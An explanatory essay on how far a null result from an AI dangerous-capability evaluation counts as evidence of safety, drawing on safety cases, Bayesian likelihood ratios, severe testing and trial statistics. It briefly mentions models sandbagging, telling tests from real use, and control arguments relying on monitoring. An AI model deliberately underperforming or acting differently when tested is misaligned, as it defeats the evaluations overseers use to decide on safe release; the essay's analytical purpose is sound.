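# When Finding No Dangerous Capability in an AI Model Is Evidence of Safety

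## What it means for a capability test to find nothing

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human guidance. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. Often they produce a null result, meaning that the model fails the tasks, scores below a threshold, or helps people no more than a search engine would. Developers cite null results when they explain why a model is safe enough to release.

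A null result is harder to interpret. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability. It may also fail because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, because the task only loosely resembled the real danger, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

### From threat model to decision

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm and how. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* divides the risk of cyberattack into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person without technical expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The threat model includes the attacker because the danger depends on what that person already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for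 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs in place (money, expertise, materials, access) and others missing. On this view, an evaluation should measure how many of the missing rungs the model supplies beyond what the actor could get from other tools.

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they pick a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the dangerous one. In cybersecurity the proxy may be a small hacking puzzle or a cyber range, which is a simulated network. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it is easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. AISI's template recommends concentrating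 on the easiest route to harm, because a model that cannot manage the easiest harmful act is very unlikely to manage a harder one.

A test's result can also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges and varied how much computing each could use. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no special skill to do it. A failure at the smaller budget is therefore poor evidence about what a model could do for an attacker who can afford the larger one. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) also want developers to fine-tune the model on the proxy task, training it further on human demonstrations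 of how to do the task, because a model that still fails after this probably lacks the ability.

The evaluators then have a score, which may be the number of tasks solved, the number of steps completed, or the difference in performance between people who had the model and people who did not. They compare it with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are needed. If the evidence shows to some stated standard that the model is below the threshold, the developer has ruled the capability out and can release the model with its ordinary safeguards. Otherwise the developer has to add protections, restrict access or hold the model back.

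### Safety cases and the inability argument

A developer whose model scores below a threshold still needs to explain why anyone should consider the model safe. A safety case provides that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The practice comes from industries such as energy and transport, where, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow every design rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system is considered unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

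Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four families. In an inability argument, the model is safe because it cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the model might cause one, but monitoring and other restrictions would stop it. Trustworthiness arguments are based on the model's good behavior, and deference arguments are based on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned credibility.

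Developers have relied on inability arguments for understandable reasons. If a model cannot do the dangerous thing, it hardly matters what the model or its users want, or whether the safeguards fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), though critical of much of the company's argument, notes that a claim of inability avoids the harder problem of proving alignment, meaning that the model's aims match those of its developers. The argument also fits what companies were already doing. Buhl and colleagues observe that company safety frameworks consist largely of dangerous capabilities, thresholds for them, and plans to measure whether models reach those thresholds. AISI points out that anyone who cites a capability evaluation as a reason to call a system safe is already making an inability argument, even if they don't say so. The argument was also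 plausible for early models because they were weak. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first and to move on to control and trustworthiness as models improved.

Even so, an inability argument can fail in several ways. According to Clymer and colleagues, failure on the proxy tasks must imply failure on the real ones, elicitation must be reliable, and the testers must be about as good at inventing harmful strategies as the people they are worried about. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use. That last condition is hard to guarantee, because outsiders can build new software around a model (scaffolding) that makes it more capable than it was when tested. AISI accepts that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold.

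### Four kinds of null result

People use the phrase "no evidence of dangerous capability" for at least four different outcomes, and they call for different follow-up questions.

- No successes in a number of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).
- A score below a threshold. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.
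- No significant difference between two groups. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, which CSIS cites, found no significant effect of AI access on completing a multistage biology task.
- No test able to detect the capability. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the field is "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

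To interpret a run of failures, readers need to know how many attempts were made and how high the true success rate could still be. To interpret a score, they need to know why the threshold was set where it was. For the laboratory trial, they need to know its power, which is the chance that a study of that size would have detected an effect worth worrying about. If no adequate test exists, there is no result to interpret, and the entry in the record should be left blank.

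An uninformative test result is easy to mistake for a pass. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on online content moderation, proposes a remedy that also suits capability tests. It recommends that evaluations separate three outcomes, "finding, no finding, and uninformative", and that evaluators fix the boundary between the last two before they extract any data. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that a weak test was good enough. Tests can also become uninformative by being too easy. Anthropic found that a version of its model Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but judged the evaluation to be saturated, meaning that models now score so near the top that the test hardly separates them.

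### How far a null result should move an estimate

Probability theory supplies a common measure for these cases. Begin with the prior odds: the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability, divided by the probability that it does not. Multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observed result is if the model is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the model is not. The product is the posterior odds, the estimate after the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to AI evaluations, and for a single null result the ratio comes to

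likelihood ratio = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a capability the model has, and q₀ is the probability that it gives a positive result for a model that lacks the capability. A ratio of 1 means that the null result is no evidence of safety. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose evaluators think there is one chance in five that a new model could carry out a certain attack, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. They run a test that finds the capability 90 percent of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm, and the test finds nothing. The likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0) = 0.1, so the posterior odds are 0.025, and the probability that the model has the capability drops from 20 percent to a little over 2 percent. If they had instead used a test that also gave no false alarms but found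 the capability only 10 percent of the time, they could still truthfully report that they found no dangerous capability, but the ratio would be 0.9, the posterior odds would be 0.225, and the probability would still be about 18 percent.

False alarms weaken a null result, but a test with many false alarms can still give a strong one if it rarely misses a dangerous model. If a procedure gives a positive result for 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of harmless ones, a null result has a ratio of about 0.67, which is weak evidence. Now suppose 99 percent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass a very easy proxy task. Passing it is a crude way to identify dangerous models, but failing it has a ratio of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which is five times stronger than a null result from the clean 90 percent test in the example above. This is why AISI's advice to look at the easiest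 route to harm makes sense. Failure at an easy task is good evidence of inability, while a model can fail a very hard task and still have a good deal of dangerous skill.

The same arithmetic shows that a null result can be evidence without being proof. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, since a success proves the ability, but cannot establish upper bounds. That is correct if an upper bound has to be certain, because no real test has a sensitivity of 100 percent and so the ratio never reaches zero. But a ratio of 0.02 is still far from 1, the value at which a null result would be no evidence at all. Kaur argues against the further conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

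The formula does not supply the value of q₁, and here the skeptics have the stronger case, because sensitivity depends on the whole test procedure. Kaur points out that changing the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling will change the measured rate of harmful results even if the model stays the same. A cyber range with a budget of 10 million tokens is therefore a different test from the same range with 100 million. An evaluator who has never tried the procedure on a model known to have the capability is guessing at q₁, and the rest of the calculation depends on that guess.

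### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In early 2025 Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was roughly right about hacking. AISI compared seven models, the newest from February 2026, and the best single run on the range The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range. AISI reported that by May a newer version of that model had also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

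AISI had meanwhile begun to build harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the range took five months to design and build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. The developers' safeguards were off, no staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum estimate of the models' ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, dates only from July.

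Other fields show a similar trend. Anthropic's tests once ruled out its higher danger level for automated research, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of their scoring range in early 2026. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's conclusion then rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Replacement tests are slow and expensive to make. In the personal essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher estimates that the human comparison runs alone, for 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. The researcher forecasts that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

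In biology, tests stopped giving a clear "no" earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also says that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability.

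Developers still use the inability argument, though. The first claim in the case about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". But models generally pass the easy tests first, and failure on those tests was the best evidence of inability. The remaining null results come increasingly from hard tests or from softer sources such as staff surveys. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure against a hardened network does little to show that a company with a weak network is safe, since GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had already solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The argument for release therefore depends more heavily on null results that are fewer and probably weaker. How much should each kind of null result lower an estimate of the danger, and how strong must it be before a decision to release a model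 can rest on it?

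## Why absence of evidence is sometimes evidence of absence

People who distrust null results often quote the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which seems to have started among geologists. In a mailing-list post titled *completing "absence of evidence..."*, Stephen Goranson (2014) traced the exact words to Thomas Sheppard's December 1895 article in *The Glacialists' Magazine* about Scandinavian boulders in England. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried such boulders. Henry Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates brought some of them over as anchors, partly because he saw no terminal moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front edge. Sheppard replied that someone had already identified a possible moraine, and that the lack of one would not have disproved the ice sheet. He credited the saying to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

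Two years later Bell himself argued from absence, as Brewer recounts in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* A rival theory held that the land had once been under the sea and that floating ice had carried the boulders there. Bell objected that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found very few. This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier position. A single glacier may fail to leave a moraine for many reasons, but it is hard to see how a sea could cover a country and leave almost no trace.

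### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance has the form "nobody has shown that this is true, so it is false". Textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. The philosopher Robinson, quoted in *Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings, 2020), thought ignorance was a good reason to suspend judgment but never a reason to take a side.

Douglas Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), defends the argument from ignorance as common and often legitimate. He says it has a second premise that people tend to leave out: if the claim were true, we would have evidence for it. We have no such evidence, so the claim is false. With that premise the argument is deductively valid, so a critic has to dispute the premise itself. Walton treats the conclusion as a presumption, to be accepted tentatively and acted on while knowledge is incomplete. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), the argumentation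 theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst still insist that the argument is fallacious.

Cummings explains that the extra premise is believable only when the body of knowledge is complete for the question at hand (she calls this the closed world assumption) and someone has searched it thoroughly. A traveler who reads the Belfast to Dublin timetable and sees no mention of Newry can conclude that the train does not stop there. If the timetable is out of date or missing a page, the conclusion no longer follows, however carefully the traveler read it.

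In her example of BSE, the cattle disease, the British public heard in the 1980s that it could keep eating beef because there was no evidence that BSE passed to humans. But diseases of this type take years to produce symptoms, so evidence could not yet have appeared even if the beef was dangerous. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease.

Cummings overstates the strength of one of her examples. She quotes a review that found "no evidence from randomised trials" that speech therapy helps children with a certain speech disorder, and treats this as strong grounds for concluding that the therapy does not work. The grounds would be strong if researchers had run several good trials and seen no benefit, but a reviewer could have written the same sentence after finding no trials at all.

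### Why a failed search must lower the probability

Walton's added premise is all or nothing, while most real searches would only probably have found the thing. Probability theory handles these cases. Let H be the claim that something exists and E the event of finding a sign of it. Write P(H | E) for the probability of H once E has happened. Before the search, the probability of H is an average of the two values it might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

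P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

An average lies between the numbers that go into it. So if finding E would raise the probability of H, failing to find E must lower it, provided that the search could have gone either way. Taken literally, then, the saying is false for any search that could have produced real evidence. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the drop:

P(H) − P(H | not E) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

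When E was unlikely from the start, the first bracket is tiny, and so is the drop.

Suppose a ranger thinks there is a 50 percent chance that leopards live in a certain valley. She leaves one camera out for one night. If there are leopards, it has a 2 percent chance of photographing one, and if there are none, there is a 0.02 percent chance that she mistakes another animal for a leopard. An apparent photograph of a leopard would raise her probability to 99 percent, while finding none would lower it to 49.5 percent. Now suppose she runs a season-long survey, with a 90 percent chance of a photograph if there are leopards and a 0.9 percent chance of a mistake if there are none. An apparent photograph would again raise her probability to 99 percent, but finding none would lower it to about 9 percent. A photograph would be equally strong evidence in both searches, so she can't use its strength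 to judge how much finding none should count.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made this asymmetry the center of *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His main example is the fossil record. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. Not finding one is only very weak evidence that they don't, because few animals fossilize and people find few of the fossils. Brewer reports that Sober thinks the saying survives because people easily treat a very small difference as none.

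Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out what the result assumes. The searcher must not already be certain, and the sign must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The searcher must also take everything else she knows into account. In Stephens's example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But suppose a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. Smooth snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear has visited, so it is not evidence. Seeing no tracks is also not evidence for someone who never looks outside, since that person would see none in either case.

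Stephens admits that his argument gives only the direction of the change, and Walton's deduction is invalid when restated in terms of probability: "If there were leopards, the survey would probably have found one; it found none; so there are probably no leopards." If the ranger had already been 99 percent sure there were leopards, perhaps because villagers had been losing goats, she would still have been about 91 percent sure after the same empty survey.

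### Nets that cannot catch small fish

Sober also discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes a lake with a net whose holes are so wide that any fish under ten inches swims through, and every fish in the catch is longer than ten inches. The catch would have contained no small fish whether the lake held thousands or none, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the null result is not evidence that the lake has no small fish.

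This is an observation selection effect, which means that the way the observer collects evidence limits what evidence they can get. The remedy is to include the method in the calculation by asking how probable it is to catch no small fish if the lake has many *and the fisherman used this net*, rather than only if the lake has many. The same correction applies to Stephens's friend with the broom.

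A selection effect is worse than ordinary weakness in a search because more searching does not fix it. If the ranger leaves her camera out for another hundred nights, each empty night will lower the odds a little. But each haul of the fisherman's net has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a hundred hauls leave the odds unchanged. The long, consistent record may well make him more confident anyway.

### Severe tests

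The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives similar advice without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, say that a claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well if the claim were false. In their example, a very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that a student knows the material, because a student who didn't would hardly ever score so well.

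They apply the idea to null results through a character called Ms Rosy. Imagine a study of the average level of lead in a population's blood, with 12 as the reference value. The researchers sample 100 people and will report a rise only if the sample average exceeds 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so they report no significant rise, and Ms Rosy infers that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, a sample average of 12.3 or lower would turn up 84 percent of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The same data support a weaker claim, that the true average is at most 12.63, with a severity of 0.95. One therefore has to ask how large a rise the data rule out, because a result of "no significant rise" may be compatible with a rise that would worry a doctor.

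Severity depends on the result as well as on the design of the study. If the sample average had been 11.8, the claim that the true average is below 12.2 would have passed with a severity of about 0.98, even though this study had only about a 17 percent chance of flagging a true average of 12.2.

A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this, since both accounts ask how probable the null result would have been if the thing were there. When a search can only find or not find something, the severity of "it is absent" after a null result equals the search's sensitivity. But severity doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose a mine detector beeps over 99 percent of mines and also over 98 percent of clear ground. When it stays silent, "no mine here" passes with a severity of 0.99, but the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.02, so the silence only halves the odds of a mine. A soldier who steps only on silent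 spots will avoid 99 percent of the mines, but he would be misled if he used the severity to judge whether a particular silent spot is safe.

Severity also differs from probability in that a claim and its denial can both have very low severity, as Mayo's essay *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013) points out. This happens whenever nobody has run a decent test. The probabilities of a claim and its denial have to add up to 1, so a Bayesian's estimate can look informed even when nobody has tested the claim.

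The longest dispute is over prior odds. As Spanos (2010) explains, the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein accuse Mayo's account of committing the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something was before the test. In the standard example, Isaac gets a high test score, but he comes from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready for college. Suppose every ready student scores that high, and so do 5 percent of the others. Isaac's probability of being ready is then about 2 percent, although a severe tester would call his score evidence of readiness. In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), Mayo replies that the rate for a randomly chosen student in the town is not the probability that Isaac is ready.

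Dethier (2025) reviews the whole exchange in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* and finds no winner. He thinks Howson misunderstood classical statistics and Achinstein relied on largely undefended assumptions about what we care about when we evaluate hypotheses. But he also thinks Mayo's case will not persuade anyone who isn't already sympathetic.

The critics seem to be right about decisions. Mayo has a point that the town's average is a poor guide to Isaac if we know more about him. But if a college admitted everyone from the town with his score, about 98 percent of them would not be ready, even though each had passed a severe test. Likewise, the ranger who began at 99 percent should not conclude that the valley is empty, even after a good survey. Severity is more useful when people disagree about the prior odds, because they can still agree on how good the search was.

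### Four conditions for relying on a null result

Bayesians and severe testers can agree that a null result is worth relying on when the search would probably have found the thing if it were there, the searchers looked in the right place, the thing could not have stayed hidden from them, and people report null results as fully as positive ones.

Archaeology shows how much the first condition depends on what one is looking for. Brewer cites Efraim Wallach's argument that human settlements leave large amounts of durable, distinctive material. If a team digs trenches across a field and finds no pottery, it has good evidence that no town stood there. The same result is much weaker evidence that no small group of hunters ever camped there for a night.

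A careful search can still be in the wrong place. Cummings describes health officials who have hepatitis A results for 10,000 restaurant workers in New York, but the scientists reviewing them read only the 2,500 from the north of the city. If all 2,500 are negative, that is good news about restaurants in the north, but it applies to the rest of the city only if the disease would spread in much the same way there.

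In 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, applied the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A government may hide weapons on purpose, so failing to find them is weaker evidence of absence than failing to find bear tracks. Evidence can also disappear without anyone hiding it. Some geologists think plate tectonics began about a billion years ago or later, because older rocks almost entirely lack certain types, such as blueschist, that may form only where plates collide. Others reply that erosion could have destroyed those rocks. Robert Stern answers that other signs of plate movement survive from nearly two billion years ago, so signs from the time in between should have survived too. His reasoning is good, but it assumes that nothing unusual destroyed the evidence from that middle period.

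Brewer, by contrast, argues from the dispute that geologists may treat the missing rocks as evidence of absence even if such old evidence was unlikely to survive, because doing so leads them to investigate erosion, preservation and how the rocks form. That is a good reason to study a hypothesis but not to believe it, and Stern evidently thinks he needs to show that the evidence would have survived.

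A search with several weaknesses is less sensitive than any one of them suggests. Say the ranger's cameras catch 95 percent of the leopards that walk past them, there is a 60 percent chance that a leopard in the valley uses one of the watched paths, and there is an 80 percent chance that it is not shy of cameras. The survey's sensitivity is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 46 percent. An empty survey would cut the odds that the valley has a leopard by slightly less than half, but anyone who considered only the cameras' 95 percent figure would think it had nearly ruled a leopard out.

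Reporting matters because most people learn of a search secondhand. A blank square on a map of sightings of a bird may mean that birdwatchers spent days there without seeing it, or that nobody went. The map can show where the bird is absent only if people also report the visits when they didn't see it. Reporting only the good results does more damage. Suppose an inspection for lead paint finds it 90 percent of the time when it is there and never gives a false alarm. One clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. But a seller might hire five inspectors, whose errors are independent, and show the buyer only a clean report. If the house does have lead paint, the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 41 percent, so the ratio is about 0.41. The buyer can't tell from the report that there were four other inspections.

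## How much a run of zero successes can show

A null result often means that a model tried a task n times and failed every time. Evaluators then want to know how high its success rate could still be. Statistics has an exact answer if every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds of another.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

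Call the success rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the stranger an unbroken run of failures becomes. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce the run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they still accept solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and taking the nth root of both sides gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

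Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this bound for small drug trials and also use it to calculate how many patients a trial needs. The cancer drug cisplatin causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. A trial needs only seven patients to conclude with 90 percent confidence that the rate is lower among those who also take a protective treatment, provided that all seven keep their hearing.

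When p is small, the 95 percent bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The rule was in the medical literature by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explained it again in 1995 because surgeons were claiming zero mortality for their series of endoscopic operations.

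After 50 failures, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 5.8 percent, and the rule gives 6 percent. After 300, the exact bound is 0.99 percent, and the rule gives 1 percent. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If all 520 fail, the exact bound is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. AISI gives a model roughly ten attempts on its cyber ranges, and ten failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 26 percent.

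The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. If a drug is tried on 50 people, the bound is 5.8 percent for every side effect that none of them had, including those the drug could never cause. Regulatory guidance nevertheless tells companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that turn up only after a drug goes on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object more generally to using 95 percent bounds in later calculations to be cautious. They prefer that analysts state what they believed before seeing the data and include the whole range of uncertainty in those calculations.

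### "No significant difference" and "below the margin"

When a test compares two groups, a null result is usually "no significant difference". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complain that doctors read this as proof that two treatments are equally good. In one trial of two treatments for internal bleeding, the researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which left a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it existed. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

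Small trials can also miss a benefit for years. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five had a significant result, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent.

To show that a difference is small, researchers must first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, before they see the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out differences beyond the margin in either direction. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, imagines a biologist who compares the heart rates of red deer when they walk and when they rut, and who has decided that any difference under 10 beats a minute is unimportant. She runs one test against the possibility that the difference is 10 or more and another against −10 or less. If she can reject both possibilities, she can report that there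 is no meaningful difference. If she can reject only one, she needs data from more deer.

Capability testers usually care only about whether a model makes attackers more successful. They can use a non-inferiority test, which drug researchers designed to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than the margin. For AI, the test shows whether the data rule out an increase in people's success larger than the margin.

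Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and 20 of 100 novices complete a task with a model's help, compared with 15 of 100 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with an increase of nearly 14 points, so the trial hasn't ruled out a worrying effect. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper bound drops to just under 8 points, which rules out a worrying effect even though the difference is now statistically significant. A safety reviewer therefore learns very little from whether a result is significant, and needs the upper bound and the margin instead.

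Null results from well-run trials can still be good evidence. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* re-examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average. The strength of the evidence varied widely and was generally greater in larger trials.

### How strongly a clean run counts

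An upper bound doesn't tell us how far to move our estimate of the danger. For that we need the likelihood ratio. Kaur works it out for a benchmark of n prompts in which no reply is harmful, comparing a dangerous model, which gives harmful replies at a rate p, with an acceptable one that gives them half as often:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

The approximation shows why rare harms are hard to test for. The ratio depends on n × p, the number of harmful replies expected from the dangerous model. If that number is close to zero, we would expect a clean run from either model, and the ratio is close to 1. With 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77 if the dangerous model gives harmful replies at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 0.07 if the rate is 1 in 100.

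Kaur turns the formula into a table of the number of independent prompts that a clean run needs:

| What the clean run should achieve | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 0.5 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Under 5% chance that the dangerous model passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
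| Likelihood ratio of 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 replies but far too few to reliably detect one that occurs once in 10,000. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often a dangerous model would produce the rarest and worst outputs.

The table also depends on what Kaur counts as acceptable. Telling a dangerous model from one that does harm half as often takes about twice as many prompts as telling it from one that never does harm. For a clean run of 299 prompts, the ratio is 0.05 when a rate of 1 in 100 is compared with a rate of zero. It rises to 0.22, which is weaker evidence, when the alternative is 1 in 200. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have 80 percent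 power to detect a difference between rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200.

None of this requires a fixed list of prompts. Kaur also covers whole test procedures, with hit rates of q₁ on dangerous models and q₀ on acceptable ones. After n independent null results, the ratio is the single-test ratio to the nth power:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If a skilled team gets a hit on 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single null result gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a hit to reach the same ratio if the dangerous rate were 1 in 1,000. A team with hit rates of 90 and 85 percent would need more than five null results. Using better testers is therefore often a more efficient way to get strong evidence than running more prompts.

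Kaur warns against counting every prompt that such a team sends as a separate trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Even then, the trials may not be independent enough. If a procedure misses 10 percent of dangerous models because they need a tool that the testers don't supply, it will miss the same models on every repetition. If it also gives no false alarms, five null results have a ratio of 0.1, the same as one null result, rather than the 0.00001 that the formula would give.

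### From harmful outputs to capabilities

Most of Kaur's calculations concern harmful outputs, where the rate is the natural measure. If the dangerous model gives 1 harmful reply in 100 and the acceptable one gives 1 in 200, then a single harmful reply in 520 replies favors the acceptable model by about 7 to 1, because the dangerous one would have given about five. This reasoning doesn't apply to capabilities, because a model that breaks into a well-defended network even once in 520 attempts has shown that it can do it.

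Kaur's brief discussion of capability is too pessimistic in concluding that a null result has a ratio of about 1 however many prompts the test has. This is right when a capable model would succeed so rarely that the testers should expect no successes anyway. But for any fixed success rate p above zero, the chance of seeing no successes in n prompts, (1 − p)^n, shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Kaur's own skilled team gets strong evidence from one null result.

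A test of harmful outputs measures willingness as well as ability. A model that refuses all 520 requests to write an attack program may still be able to write every program, and someone who finds a way around the refusals would discover this. Failures are evidence of inability only if the model was trying to succeed.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, ask when testers may conclude that a model's true success rate is below a policy threshold, p₀. They assume that the rate is at or above the threshold unless the data give enough reason to reject that assumption. For a threshold of 5 percent and the usual 5 percent risk of error, rejecting it takes at least 59 attempts without a success, or 93 with no more than one.

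Power in this test now means the chance of clearing a model that should pass. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent is well below the threshold, but it would fail all 59 attempts, and so be cleared, only 55 percent of the time. Under the rule that allows one success in 93 attempts, it would be cleared 76 percent of the time. A developer who wants a fair chance of clearing a weak model therefore has a reason to run more attempts.

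Because some attempts are expensive, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which they find needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The testers update the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop as soon as it is low enough to clear the model or high enough to flag it. With a dangerous rate of 5 percent and an acceptable one of 1 percent, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each success multiplies it by 5. It takes 73 straight failures to bring the ratio below 0.05, and one success cancels about 39 failures. The testers have to fix the stopping points in advance, because the 5 percent error rate no longer holds if they add attempts whenever they dislike the result so far.

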